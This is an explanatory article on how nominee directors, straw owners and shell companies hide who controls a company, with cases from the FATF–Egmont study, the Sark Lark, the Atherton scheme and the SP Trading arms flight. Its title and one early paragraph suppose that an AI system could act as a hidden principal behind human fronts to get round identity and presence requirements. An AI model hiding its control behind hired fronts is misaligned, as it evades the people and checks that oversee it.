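# Nominee directors, straw owners and hired fronts: how people conceal who controls a company, and whether an AI could use them

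## What is a nominee, and how can the name on the register differ from the person in control?

A nominee is a person or company that signs documents, appears in records or holds property in its own name for someone else, who keeps control and takes the benefit. The practice is old, mostly routine and legal in most countries. Stockbrokers, pension funds, joint ventures and families all use nominees. People also use them in bribery, tax fraud and sanctions evasion, because the company register then shows the nominee's name instead of the name of the person in control.

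The person or body behind the nominee is the principal. Usually the principal is someone who does not want to be named or cannot be, such as a banned director or a foreigner with no local address. It can also be a company or a government agency, and in principle it could be an AI system, which has no passport to show a bank. All of them face a presence requirement, which is any rule or practice that requires a living person to prove their identity, sign, appear or reside somewhere.

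Formal rules call the principal the "nominator". The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the world's standards against money laundering, added "nominator" and "nominee shareholder or director" to its glossary only in March 2022, when it toughened Recommendation 24, its standard on company ownership. It explained the terms a year later in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023). Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from the financial regulator of the Caribbean island of Nevis, repeats the wording. A nominee director "routinely exercises the functions of the director" on the nominator's direct or indirect instructions, and is never the company's beneficial owner. A nominee shareholder holds shares that in substance belong to the nominator, and votes them as the nominator instructs.

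A director holds an office and makes decisions for the company, while a shareholder owns shares in it and can vote the directors out. Someone who hires a nominee for only one of these roles may still appear in the public record in the other.

### Title, benefit and control

Legal title belongs to the person the law treats as the owner on paper, which for company shares is normally whoever is listed in the company's register of members. Beneficial ownership has two meanings. In English trust law, where the term comes from, the beneficial owner is the person entitled to the benefit of property, who can be a company. In anti-money-laundering rules, the beneficial owner is always the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset, whatever the register shows. The second meaning is the one that matters for nominees. Control is the practical power to decide things such as how to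 vote the shares, who sits on the board and where the money goes.

Someone who sets up a company to run a corner shop, owns all its shares and is its only director has title, benefit and control. Fairly ordinary documents can divide these among different people.

A trust separates legal ownership of shares from the right to benefit from them. N, the registered shareholder, signs a declaration of trust stating that N holds the shares for P. From then on, the dividends belong to P, as do the proceeds if N sells the shares. N usually has to vote as P directs. English company law forbids a company to enter notice of a trust in its register of members, so that the company can deal with the registered holder without looking into private arrangements. A register that lists only N is therefore complete under that law, although an outsider cannot learn about P from it.

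P controls a nominee director through a contract in which N agrees to act on P's instructions, and P agrees to pay a fee and commonly to cover N's losses. This agreement can conflict with UK law, under which a nominee owes the company the same duties as any other director, including a duty to exercise independent judgment. A person whose directions the board is accustomed to follow is called a "shadow director" and can owe a director's duties too. P therefore makes the decisions under the contract, but N remains legally answerable for them.

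A power of attorney gives practical authority back to the principal. The company, acting through N, authorises P to sign for it, for example to run a bank account or sell a building. Public registers of directors do not list people who hold a power of attorney, so P can run the business day to day without appearing on them, although the bank that opened the account will normally hold a copy of the document.

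And there may be no document at all. If N is P's brother-in-law, the arrangement can rest on loyalty, money or fear.

### The ownership arithmetic

Suppose a company's register lists N as holding 100% of the shares, but N has signed a declaration of trust under which 70% belong to P and 30% to Q. Many disclosure rules require a company to name everyone whose stake is above 25%.

| Person | Share on the register | Share under the trust | Above 25% in substance? |
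|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% | No |
| P | none | 70% | Yes |
| Q | none | 30% | Yes |

In the UK, the declared beneficial owner of a company is called a "person with significant control", and one way to become one is to hold more than 25% of the shares or votes. UK rules treat shares held by a nominee as the principal's, so P and Q both pass the threshold, and an honest filing would name them and leave N out. An outsider who saw only the register of members would wrongly count N as a beneficial owner and miss P and Q, who together own the whole company.

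If the split were 80 and 20, even an honest filing would leave out Q, because a 20% stake is below the threshold. Threshold rules omit smaller stakes by design, even when there is no nominee. The split also doesn't determine who has control. Even with the original 30% of the benefit, Q would have no say if the trust deed let P alone tell N how to vote.

Chains of companies need one more step. R owns 60% of company X, and X owns 50% of company Y. R's interest in Y is the product of the two:

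0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%.

R exceeds the 25% threshold in Y without directly holding any Y shares. Whoever owns the other 40% of X has a 20% interest in Y (0.40 × 0.50), which is below the threshold.

Multiplying the stakes measures a person's share of the benefit, but it can badly understate their control. Suppose X owns 40% of Y instead of 50%. R's interest drops to 24%, just under the threshold, so a rule that only multiplied would miss R. But R has a majority of X and therefore decides how X votes all its shares in Y, and 40% of the votes may be the largest block. UK rules deal with this by treating a person who has a majority stake in X as holding everything that X holds.

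Neither method helps if a name in the chain is false. If the register of X lists a friend of R's as the 60% holder in place of R, every calculation above is still arithmetically correct, but it leads to the friend.

### Hired nominees and straw owners

A formal nominee provides the service professionally, usually under a contract. HMRC's *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance from the UK tax authority, describes the firms its inspectors encounter, which advertise nominees online for an annual fee. Many of these firms also form companies, and some sell formation, nominee and mailbox together, with bulk discounts. A business that forms companies and supplies addresses, directors or shareholders for them is called a company service provider.

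A straw owner is an informal nominee who poses as the real owner. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a study of 106 cases, lists the typical ones as spouses, children, extended family and other personal or business associates. Recruited strangers do it too. (The Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units, the offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions.)

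A formal nominee should have a contract and a client file, which an investigator with the right powers can demand. In countries that regulate the business, the provider must also carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying its client and the client's beneficial owner and understanding what the company is for. A straw owner who is asked who owns the company answers "I do", and there may be no file. The two types can overlap, since a professional can lie about the client, and a cousin can sign a proper declaration of trust and disclose it to everyone who asks. Still, the distinction between them is a better guide to how hard a case will be than whether the nominee took a fee.

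In *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank study of the nominee market, Nielson and Sharman treat nominees as agents of the principals who control shell companies. The nominee holds legal title, so a dishonest one could sell the shares or empty the account. The trust deed and the power of attorney give the principal a hold over the nominee that a court will enforce. But someone hiding stolen money can hardly go to court, which probably helps explain why some principals use their spouses and children as nominees.

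FATF and the Egmont Group found that in most of the 106 cases, the owner combined some direct control with layers of companies and other people acting on the owner's behalf. Few owners relied on indirect control alone. Direct control leaves traces, so owners' reluctance to give it up helps investigators.

### Shell, front and shelf companies

Nominees are people, or companies standing in for people. Nominees front several kinds of company, and the terms for these are easy to confuse.

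A shell company has no independent operations, significant assets or staff, but its existence on paper is enough for it to own a house or hold a bank account. A front company is a working business that disguises someone else's activity, such as a restaurant that serves real diners but also passes drug money through its till. A shelf company is formed and then left dormant until someone buys it. The buyer pays mostly for its age, because a company formed six years ago looks more established than one formed last week. A shelf company is normally a shell when it is sold, and may become a front afterwards.

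*The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011) describes a Kenyan contract that shows how well a shell company can hide who controls it. In 2002 the government of Kenya invited bids for a new passport printing system. A French firm bid €6 million. The government instead signed a €31.89 million contract with Anglo-Leasing and Finance Ltd., an unknown UK company whose registered address was a post office box in Liverpool, and which proposed to subcontract the work to the same French firm. Material that whistle-blowers leaked to the press suggested that senior politicians meant to keep the difference. Attempts to investigate failed because nobody could find out who controlled Anglo-Leasing, and when the book came out in 2011, no court had convicted anyone of corruption over the contract.

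Shells were also the main vehicle in the 106 cases. FATF and the Egmont Group found front companies and bearer shares less often. Bearer shares belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. Fronts may be undercounted, because a scheme inside a company with real invoices and customers may be harder to notice.

### Why most countries allow nominees

Some people want privacy for reasons unrelated to crime. A developer buying adjoining plots does not want the last seller to know who the buyer is, and a person with a stalker does not want their home address in a public file.

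Rules requiring local directors also create demand for nominees. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there. A foreign founder who does not plan to move has to find a resident to serve as director, and firms supply one for a fee. The guidance quoted by Nevis FSRC gives "resident director" as another name for a nominee director.

Investors use nominees openly. A fund that buys a fifth of a company often bargains for a seat on the board, and the person in that seat is the fund's nominee. *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), a submission by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, is otherwise hostile to nominees but accepts this use. It asks in return that such directors hold a licence and that a government authority keep a record of the nominator and the nominator's beneficial owners.

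The largest use of nominees by value is in stock trading, though few shareholders notice it. Stock exchanges could not settle millions of trades a day if each one required a change to a company's register, so brokers and depositories hold the shares in the name of a nominee company and record customers' holdings in their own books. In the United States, one nominee, Cede & Co., has legal title to most publicly traded stock.

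A general ban on nominees would break that system, or would need so many exceptions that it would no longer be general. It would also do little about straw owners. A woman who holds shares for her husband appears in every document as their owner, and a ban would give officials no new way to tell that she is holding them for someone else. These are good reasons to permit nominees in some form, but weaker reasons to permit the anonymous packages sold online. HMRC takes the purpose of a nominee service to be hiding the directors or beneficial owners, so it regards the firms that sell it as an increased risk. That description seems about right for a nominee bundled with a mailbox, though it would be unfair to a share depository.

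In 2018, FATF and the Egmont Group similarly noted that appointing nominees is lawful in most countries, but called the continuing merits of the practice "questionable" given how criminals use it. Since then, lawmakers have mostly moved towards requiring disclosure. *Transparency, Licensing or Prohibition*, a survey by the legal publisher Chambers, gives the British Virgin Islands as an example. Since 2 January 2025, a company there has had to tell the registrar when a shareholder is a nominee, who the nominator is, and when the arrangement starts and ends. The territory did not ban nominee directors, and the public cannot see the register of members that companies must now file.

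### What the 106 cases show

*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* is still the broadest official study of how criminals use these arrangements. The FATF and the Egmont Group published it in July 2018, drawing on case studies from 34 jurisdictions, interviews, intelligence reports and private-sector comments. They also added a separate list of warning signs.

Nominees appeared in a large majority of the cases, and the study identifies informal nominees as the particular weakness. It also notes that, besides hiding a name, nominees helped principals get around national limits on who may own a company and court orders banning them from acting as directors.

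Most of the cases also involved a professional, and the study judged about half of these intermediaries complicit. That figure is soft. The case files did not always state whether the professional knew, so somebody had to infer it, and investigators in some countries told the study that in their experience complicity was the more common state of affairs. The professions differed a good deal:

- Company service providers were the most numerous. They rarely designed a scheme and tended to carry out orders from a client or another professional, often abroad. Where they were at fault, it was more often wilful blindness than full participation.
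- Accountants were the least numerous and the most likely to be complicit. They also made up the largest share of the people who designed and promoted schemes, perhaps because an accountant is hard to fool and criminals avoid one whose help they have not secured beforehand.
- Lawyers fell in between. A number of them seemed not to know what they were part of. They were the likeliest of the three to handle property purchases, and legal privilege sometimes kept investigators from learning who the owner was.

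Only four intermediaries in the collection spotted something suspicious and reported it. If most of the 106 cases involved a professional, at least 54 did, which puts the reporting rate below 8%. All four worked in countries that regulate their professions against money laundering. Four reports are too few to show that regulation works, and professionals with no duty to report would seldom do so anyway. In a separate FATF review, 17% of jurisdictions placed no anti-money-laundering duties on lawyers, accountants, company service providers and similar businesses.

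These percentages describe only schemes that authorities found, understood well enough to write up, and chose to submit. Schemes that nobody caught may well look different, with better nominees or fewer mistakes. The four reports may understate how often professionals object, because a provider who turned away a bad client, or whose early report stopped a scheme before it started, would leave no case to submit. But reports also help authorities find cases, which ought to push the number up.

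The collection also contains no innocent cases. It shows that nominees are common among detected concealment schemes, but not how likely a company with a nominee is to be hiding a crime. Estimating that would require knowing how many harmless companies use nominees, and the study did not count those. The same limit applies to the roughly 150 corruption cases that van der Does de Willebois and colleagues reviewed seven years earlier. In the vast majority of them, someone had misused a company, trust or similar vehicle to hide the money trail, but those cases had also already come to light.

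## How did signing for thousands of companies become a trade, and why did the Sark ban not end it?

Sark is an island in the English Channel. It belongs to the Bailiwick of Guernsey, a self-governing Crown Dependency that is not part of the UK. In the late 1990s Sark had 575 inhabitants and no company tax, company law or regulator for directors. From the 1980s some residents made a business of serving as nominee directors, often for companies they knew almost nothing about, a practice people called the "Sark Lark".

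The best official description comes from a former UK Treasury director who reviewed the islands for the Home Secretary. Edwards (1998), in *Review of Financial Regulation in the Crown Dependencies*, estimated that Sark residents held around 15,000 directorships or more, about 26 per resident. Three residents appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each, which together made up somewhere between a third and three-fifths of the total. Edwards offered these figures only as orders of magnitude, because they left out companies registered in the Caribbean and may have included some that no longer existed.

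The most repeated story about Sark is that its only postman was a director of over 2,000 companies. Tax Research UK's *The Sark Lark continues* (2012), a post on a campaigner's blog, reports this as a rumour, and there is no good reason to treat it as fact. The number is plausible given what Edwards found, but he did not name the three residents or give their jobs.

### Why the directors had to live on Sark

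Before a country taxes a company on all its profits, it has to decide whether the company is resident there. Under the traditional British test, a company resides where its central management and control take place, which need not be where it is registered. If the directors lived and met on Sark, the owner could claim that they managed the company there, and Sark would not tax it. If the directors only signed what the owner sent them, the owner was managing the company from home and the claim was false, but a tax office had to discover and prove this.

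In the 1980s the customers were mostly foreign-owned Guernsey and Jersey companies. They could get tax-exempt status if they were managed elsewhere, so they each appointed two Sark residents as directors and held board meetings on Sark. Guernsey and Jersey ended this by letting exempt companies hold board meetings at home.

By the time Edwards wrote, most of the customers he could identify were companies registered in the Isle of Man but not resident there for tax. The owner paid the Isle of Man £750 a year, plus around £100 a year for a couple of Sark directors. The Isle of Man did not ask who the beneficial owner was, and Sark required no information at all. Edwards also heard that some directors gave the owner a general power of attorney and an undated letter of resignation. With these, the owner could run the company and dismiss the director at any time.

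Some owners of British companies presumably wanted Sark directors for secrecy, or to have somebody else be answerable, rather than for tax. According to *Residents are tops in Sark Lark money spinner*, an Irish Times article written before the courts intervened, Britain began taxing all British-registered companies in 1988, wherever their directors lived. A Sark director should have been of little use for tax to a British company after that, yet Sark residents still sat on the boards of many British companies ten years later.

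Locals used to meet visitors off the ferry and offer themselves as directors. By the late 1990s the business was more discreet, and customers came through banks, accountants and company formation agents. Mr Brannam, chairman of the island's association of directors, told The Irish Times that members took no walk-in business and expected the intermediary to tell them what each company was for. That safeguard depended on an intermediary who was also being paid to set up the company. Brannam put the average resident's earnings from the work at £20,000 to £40,000 a year.

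It could go badly wrong. One Sark resident lent his name to Mil-Tec, an Isle of Man company that shipped rifles, rockets and ammunition to Rwanda for use in the 1994 genocide, as told in ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies*. (ICIJ is the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.)

### The case against Philip Croshaw

The British government chose to make an example of Philip Croshaw, a Sark resident who did not belong to Brannam's association. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reported that by January 1999, 3,378 companies were paying Croshaw between £50 and £400 each for his name. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, he could have given each company about 35 minutes. If they all paid annually, even the lowest fee would have brought in nearly £170,000 a year.

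Other counts differ: the Irish Times had earlier put his British directorships alone at 2,041 or more, while Piggott gave 1,312 directorships and other posts in British companies, not counting the one that brought him to court. He may have resigned from some in between, and companies of this sort were formed and dissolved quickly.

Croshaw went to court over Oldham Vehicle Contracts, a car hire firm that collapsed with debts of £570,000. The trade department alleged that he had fronted for the firm's real director, whom a court had already banned from the role. He offered no defence, and in January 1999 the High Court in Manchester disqualified him from acting as a director of any UK company. The court also dealt with five offences under the Unsolicited Goods and Services Act by another company where he was a director, and he was convicted although he had known nothing of what that company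 did.

Mr Justice Blackburne said the court would not tolerate someone who "takes on the directorship of so many companies and then totally abrogates responsibility". The trade department published the remark, and David Leigh later repeated it in ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*. Croshaw's failure to do the job mattered more than the number of companies. Holding more than 3,000 directorships broke no law, but it made it obvious that he could not have done the work.

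The court had banned one man, Croshaw, from the boards of companies in one country. Kim Howells, the minister responsible, nevertheless announced that the courts had "effectively outlawed this abuse", and his department spoke of a "fatal blow". Piggott reported that Croshaw might still be a director of more than 2,000 companies in Dublin and the Isle of Man. When a Guernsey court also banned him that June, he lost five directorships.

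### Guernsey starts to license directors

Guernsey's broader response, set out in States of Guernsey's *The Regulation of Fiduciaries, Administration Businesses and Company Directors* (2000), was to prohibit anyone in the Bailiwick, including Sark, from providing trust, company or director services as a business without a licence. Edwards had recommended something similar. He did not want a fixed limit on directorships, but suggested that a director with more than about five trading companies, or 30 that only held assets, should perhaps have to consult the regulator.

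The law took effect slowly because existing firms could carry on until the regulator had finally decided their applications. A Wyoming company trading as Sark Offshore Consultancy, which advertised in English and Russian, applied for a licence in March 2001. The regulator refused it in August 2003, and the firm appealed first to Sark's own court and then to the Royal Court of Guernsey. The Royal Court dismissed the second appeal in *Castle Company Management LLC and the Guernsey Financial Services Commission* (2004), almost three and a half years after the application.

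Even then the firm's directors did not stop. The trade publication International Adviser reported that the couple behind it, Michael and Belinda Doyle, ran an unlicensed business from 2004 to 2012 and are believed to have been nominee directors of 300 companies in that time. Both went to prison, and orders sought by the regulator banned them from being directors for 15 years. So the licensing law was enforced on Sark itself, although it took eight years to stop one couple. The trade on the island had already shrunk. One director told Piggott that fewer than 100 residents were still in it after the Manchester ruling, and Brannam expected fewer than 30 by the time the new law passed.

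### Nevis, Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius and Vanuatu

In November 2012 ICIJ, the Guardian and the BBC published what they had found in leaked files from offshore company service providers and in public registers. Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) summarised the result: 28 nominee directors, most of them British, fronted more than 21,500 companies. Several had come from Sark. The counts below, for some of them and for others in the same business, come from ICIJ's article on the scattering of the Sark directors, except those for Sarah and Edward Petre-Mears, which come from a separate ICIJ article about the couple:

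| Nominees | Where they worked | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Petre-Mears | Sark, then Nevis | more than 1,200 |
| Edward Petre-Mears | Sark, then Nevis | at least 1,100 |
| Eight people linked to Atlas Corporate Services | Cyprus, then Dubai and Mauritius | 1,830 in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), 3,613 in the UK |
| Sean Hogan | Cyprus | nearly 100 in the BVI, 810 in the UK |
| Geoffrey and Ian Taylor | Vanuatu | 291 in the BVI, 442 in the UK |

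These totals cannot show whether the trade had grown since 1998, because Edwards counted directorships on one island at one time, while the journalists counted companies around the world, including some that the nominees had already left. But the table shows that 13 years after the "fatal blow", individuals were still taking on hundreds or thousands of companies each.

The Petre-Mearses are the clearest case of people moving in response to regulation. According to Guernsey Press' *Half-brother of Olympic gold medallist accused of being 'sham director'*, they are understood to have left Sark just after Guernsey introduced licensing. John Parker, the British agent who registered companies with Sarah Petre-Mears as director, wrote in an email that the UK was trying to stop the Sark Lark and the couple had acted "before it was forced upon them".

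ICIJ also reported that for years a courier took batches of company papers overseas for Sarah Petre-Mears to sign in return for cash. She passed resolutions, allotted shares and helped to set up bank accounts, apparently without needing to know much about the customers. The UK register gave 12 addresses for her, and only one, a cottage on Sark, looked like a home. Reporters eventually found her villa on Nevis, but she did not want to discuss the allegations. The journalists concluded that her directorships were a sham. No court had tested that conclusion, but it is hard to think of another explanation for one person directing 1,200 companies and signing their papers in batches for cash.

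Jesse Hester, a former neighbour of the couple on Sark, founded Atlas in Cyprus before moving to Dubai and then Mauritius. He used the old Sark sales pitch, offering owners anonymity and saying the main advantage was to put "management and control" firmly outside a high-tax country. Geoffrey Taylor, from Cleethorpes, had no reported connection with Sark. He offered customers the use of "Lord Stubbington", a manorial title he had bought, to give their companies credibility.

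Some of the nominees' defence is reasonable. What they did was not in itself illegal, and they generally said they were protecting legitimate privacy. Hester's lawyer said his client was a genuine director who could refuse to sign documents, change bank mandates and resign, and that the intermediaries checked customers' identities. Ian Taylor said only a handful of the family's companies had been misused, and that some customers faced discrimination because of their nationality or wanted privacy from jealous relatives. Parker compared his arrangements with those of every large financial institution.

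Parker's comparison fails because a bank's nominee company does not pretend to run the businesses whose shares it holds. Hester's argument is better, but a right to refuse is of little use to a director who doesn't know enough to exercise it, and few directors with several hundred companies each could know enough. The Taylors may well have been right that only a small share of the companies were misused. Jason Sharman, who co-wrote the World Bank study of the nominee market, told ICIJ that most offshore companies and nominee directors were up to "pretty boring things", but added that anyone doing something bad would certainly use a nominee.

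### Why the trade could move

Nominees could leave Sark and do the same work from another island, because they needed only a name, an address in a suitable country and a way to receive documents. The agents who found the customers did not have to move. Parker's agency was in Northamptonshire, and other nominees got their work from agents in London and Moscow. When a director left Sark, the agent only had to send the courier to a different address.

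The new hosts had little reason to object. A spokeswoman for the premier of Nevis told the Guardian that offshore companies were one of the reasons the islands were doing well, and that if Britain was upset about its lost tax, "that's not really a problem for us". Sark's finance committee had likewise told the Guernsey regulator in 2001 that it wanted to attract business that Guernsey had turned away as too small.

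British officials also could not easily pursue the directors abroad. They could disqualify someone from UK boards but not from boards in the British Virgin Islands, and Sharman thought they were very unlikely to seek the extradition of a foreign nominee.

Brannam had predicted this, telling The Irish Times that if Ireland outlawed the companies his members served, the business "would just move to another jurisdiction". Edwards also expected other financial centres to host such schemes even if the Isle of Man changed its rules. He wrote that countries across the world could, in theory, act together to remove the demand. Sark's history gives that idea some support, because the 1980s version of the trade stopped when Guernsey and Jersey changed the tax rule that had created it. But owners who wanted secrecy still had a reason to hire a Sark director.

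### The Atherton scheme

After the 2012 reports, the UK business secretary, Vince Cable, promised to review the nominee director industry, as Tax Journal's *Offshore secrets Cable will investigate sham company directors* (2012) recorded. Mass directorship continued, including in mainland Britain. In January 2025 Neville Taylor accepted a nine-year ban. The Insolvency Service's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* listed at least 196 companies at his address in a small Herefordshire town and more than 250 at others in Telford, Wakefield and Dunfermline.

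Taylor's customers were directors of failing companies who wanted to leave before a liquidator arrived, and they did not need a foreign tax residence. The Insolvency Service's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties* describes how a firm called Atherton advertised a corporate rescue service, for which directors paid between £5,000 and £20,000. Their company was then sold for £1, and new owners and directors took over. The old directors could walk away from its debts without the scrutiny of a formal insolvency.

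Atherton paid Taylor £266,914. The Insolvency Service once described this as payment for becoming sole director of more than 400 companies, or roughly £600 each, but its later notice mentions only 12. His ban rests on those 12, which had stopped trading before he took over. Their last filed accounts showed combined assets of £8.28 million, but the estimate when they entered liquidation was £676,169. Failing companies lose value and old accounts can overstate assets, so the missing £7.6 million is not necessarily all money that someone took. But Taylor had made little or no attempt to secure the records that would have shown where it went.

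The scheme needed owners as well as directors. One holding company, Namare GRP, became the sole owner and registered person with significant control of at least 171 businesses, and another holding company already owned at least 58. Suzanne Harley-Davies, who was a director of both holding companies with Taylor, said she had no part in creating or running the scheme. The Insolvency Service accepted that she was not involved but found that she had made only "limited enquiries", and she received a four-year ban in May 2026. Two sisters who took control of 138 companies had received seven-year bans.

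Taylor used his own name, so the identity verification that the UK has since introduced for directors would not by itself have stopped him. The hundreds of appointments were also on the public register. As with Croshaw, the authorities banned him over companies that had already failed, after creditors had lost their money. The courts have closed Atherton's main companies and several that supported them. Credit Connect's *Seven-year ban for cleaning director who used Atherton scheme* reports that criminal investigations were still under way in 2026 and that investigators had executed six search warrants.

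## Who agrees to be a front, and what are they told?

Neville Taylor, who became director of more than 400 failing companies for Atherton, knew who was paying him. Many nominees know less, and some do not know they are nominees. How much a nominee knows affects what they can tell an investigator, how much blame a court assigns them and how far the principal can depend on them.

| What the nominee knows | Example |
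|---|---|
| Who the principal is | An investment fund's declared representative on a board; Neville Taylor |
| That a principal exists, but not who it is | Lu Zhang, an office manager in Auckland and director of more than 70 companies |
| A false story about the client or the work | Aviation brokers in Kyiv who said they thought they were moving oil equipment |
| Nothing about the company, because someone bought or stole their identity | A driver near Moscow whose name was on a bank account that handled hundreds of millions of dollars |

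Relatives usually belong in the top row, since a spouse generally knows whose shares they are. But a nominee can know the principal very well and still not know what they have signed. One lawyer gave an example in a comment on *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025), an article by the British tax think tank Tax Policy Associates. She recalled signing a form as a junior because the senior partner asked her to. She had the impression that it concerned National Insurance, and realised what she had done only after Companies House, the UK company registry, contacted her.

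Professional nominees usually know that there is a client and don't ask for more detail. Their signatures on contracts are little evidence of what they understood. *The Latvian Proxies* (2012), by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, traced two nominees, Erik Vanagels and Stan Gorin, through hundreds of companies. The cargo ship Faina was carrying 33 tanks when Somali pirates seized it in 2008. Its owner on paper was a Panamanian company, whose president and secretary were two more Panamanian companies. Vanagels was president of one of these and Gorin its treasurer, and in the other they swapped titles. OCCRP thought the two men probably only lent their names, but could not be sure.

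### The SP Trading flight

Lu Zhang came to New Zealand from China in 2001, took a diploma in business and worked at a Burger King. She then became office manager in a company formation business run by the Taylors, the same family that lent its customers the title of "Lord Stubbington". She registered companies that the Taylors sold abroad and was the local director of each. OCCRP's *Kiss the Global Registry* quotes her calling the work "a very basic administrative job". She filed documents, checked emails and looked after the office. She received about $20 for each company she directed, or roughly $1,500 for the 74 companies over which she was later taken to court.

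One of the 74 was SP Trading Ltd, which the Taylors' firm, GT Group, formed around July 2009. Its only shareholder on paper was VicAm, another Taylor company, which was also the nominee shareholder of more than 1,000 other companies. GT Group said a British company had ordered SP Trading. Woods (2010) concluded in *The exposed nominee*, based on GT Group's own statement, that the firm had supplied the company, the director and the shareholder without knowing who would ultimately be in control. Woods, a former detective who specialised in money laundering, disapproved of this. Ian Taylor answered that GT Group was "a service provider, not a detective agency".

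The people who used SP Trading were aviation brokers in Kyiv. *Ambushed in Bangkok?* (Finardi, Danssaert and Johnson-Thomas, 2013) reconstructs the case from contracts, emails and interviews. In November 2009 a Hong Kong company called Union Top Management asked SP Trading to arrange five cargo flights. Its contact was a "Natasha" with Hong Kong phone and fax numbers. The first flight was to carry telecommunications equipment from Ukraine to Bangkok.

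On 3 December the brokers received an email signed Natasha but sent from an account in the name of Dario Cabreros. The sender postponed the first cargo at the request of "the client's client" and told the brokers to concentrate on another, urgent cargo, for which the plane had to be in Pyongyang by 10 December. The sender promised details of the final recipient as soon as possible. According to the brokers, two men calling themselves Oleg and Igor also visited the Kyiv office that month on behalf of Union Top Management. SP Trading leased an Ilyushin-76, with its crew, from a Georgian airline.

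The plane picked up its cargo in North Korea and stopped in Bangkok to refuel, before a planned onward flight to Ukraine and then Tehran. On 12 December Thai authorities, acting on a tip from US intelligence, seized it and found 35 tons of arms, including rocket-propelled grenades and launchers for surface-to-air missiles. The flight breached the UN arms embargo on North Korea. The shipping papers prepared before the plane left Ukraine listed the cargo as spare parts for oil drilling equipment, and the North Korean airline's waybill listed it as "mechanical parts". Union Top Management's representatives disappeared on the day of the seizure.

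Accounts differ on whether the brokers believed the oil equipment story. SP Trading said in a statement published by GT Group that it had demanded a full packing list before signing, and that neither it nor the crew could have imagined that the papers were false. The UN Panel of Experts (2013), which monitored the sanctions on North Korea, disagreed and accused three people of complicity. Finardi and colleagues rejected the accusation, arguing that the Panel had got the aircraft's history wrong and had treated normal lease terms as suspicious. They had also been told that the Panel never contacted the three people.

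Those are serious faults in an accusation, although Finardi and colleagues took some of their evidence from the managers whose innocence was in question. The emails can support either side. They show somebody giving the brokers a cover story, as one would to people who did not know the plan. They also show the brokers accepting an urgent cargo from North Korea for a recipient to be named later, which an honest broker in a hurry might do but probably should not.

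Nobody has publicly established who was behind Union Top Management or who paid for the weapons, which were worth an estimated $16 million to $18 million. Oxfam's *Brokers Without Borders* (2010) called SP Trading one of as many as eight companies involved, whereas NK News later reported that UN and government investigators had found dozens of shell companies involving at least 16 countries. Thailand released the five crew members, who said they had not known what they were carrying. Newsday's *Thailand to deport crew of NKorean weapons plane* reported their transfer to the immigration police.

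Zhang was one of the first people the authorities questioned, and they soon realised that she knew nothing about the flight. They then looked at her other companies and found that on 74 forms she had entered the office address in the box for her residential address, as the Taylors had told her to. She pleaded guilty to 74 charges of knowingly making a false statement, each with a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of NZ$200,000. She told a New Zealand website that she and her husband had a mortgage and a lawyer to pay, and did not want more stress for the family.

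A district judge convicted her in November 2010 and imposed no further penalty. She appealed, asking the court to remove the convictions because they might harm her immigration status. In *Lu Zhang v Ministry of Economic Development* (2011), the High Court of New Zealand dismissed the appeal, but Justice Asher agreed that she was "not in the slightest way implicated" in moving the weapons, and that the flight would have gone ahead whichever address she had written. He also recorded that she was the only person prosecuted over events connected to the flight. The district judge had noted that officials did not normally prosecute people for such false addresses, and usually just sent a letter asking for an explanation.

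Zhang resigned from all her companies. Another nominee, in Vanuatu, replaced her at SP Trading. New Zealand has since required every company to have a director who lives in New Zealand or Australia, but Zhang would have met that requirement. The financial news site interest.co.nz reports FATF's criticism that the authorities cannot tell whether a resident director is a nominee, or for whom.

### The driver and the Latvian account

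GT Group also registered Tormex Ltd in February 2007. Its first director was Stella Port-Louis, a professional nominee in the Seychelles whose name was on 577 New Zealand companies, 164 British ones and at least 90 in Wyoming. OCCRP's *The Phantom Accounts* found that she was in charge of Tormex for only hours. On the day it was formed, she signed a power of attorney that gave control, on paper, to a driver who lived modestly outside Moscow.

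He had never heard of Tormex until the reporters contacted him. A few years earlier, a colleague had offered him a way to earn some money and told him he wouldn't have to do anything, because they only needed his passport details. He signed some documents in English, which he could not read. "I really needed the money," he told OCCRP. He did not say how much he was paid, but a former Russian tax police officer put the usual price of a passport at $100 to $300.

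In May 2007 someone used his name and signature to open an account for Tormex at a bank in Latvia, and money passed through it at a rate of more than $680 million a year. OCCRP's reporters contacted firms that had traded with Tormex and found only one deal in which goods were delivered. More often, the buyer cancelled the contract after paying, and a different offshore company returned the money. OCCRP could not find out who ran the operation. Investigators who got past the New Zealand register would find Port-Louis and then the driver, who could tell them about a colleague whose name he had forgotten.

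Re:Baltica's *Tormex Users* (2011), which draws on more than 500 pages of the account's records, reports that many of Tormex's trading partners also led back to nominees, some willing and some not. Munteanu, Anin and colleagues, who worked on the same investigation, described scores of people whose identities others had borrowed or stolen. Willing nominees are hard to tell from unwilling ones afterwards, because someone who sold a passport copy for $200 has good reason to say it was stolen, and a real victim of theft may be unable to prove that they never agreed.

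### Directors recruited on Facebook

The largest known group of recruited directors worked for a British tax fraud. Since 2014 the UK government has given small employers an allowance against National Insurance, the payroll tax. The allowance was £4,000 a year for each company when the BBC investigated the fraud. A recruitment agency with thousands of temporary workers could cut its bill by spreading them over hundreds of tiny employers, known as mini umbrella companies, each claiming its own allowance.

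After HMRC restricted the tax incentives to companies with UK directors, the organisers looked on Facebook for British people to serve as a director of each company. The BBC's *Thousands recruited to front UK firms in 'tax dodge'* counted more than 48,000 of these companies over five years. If each had claimed the full allowance once, the cost would have been £192 million.

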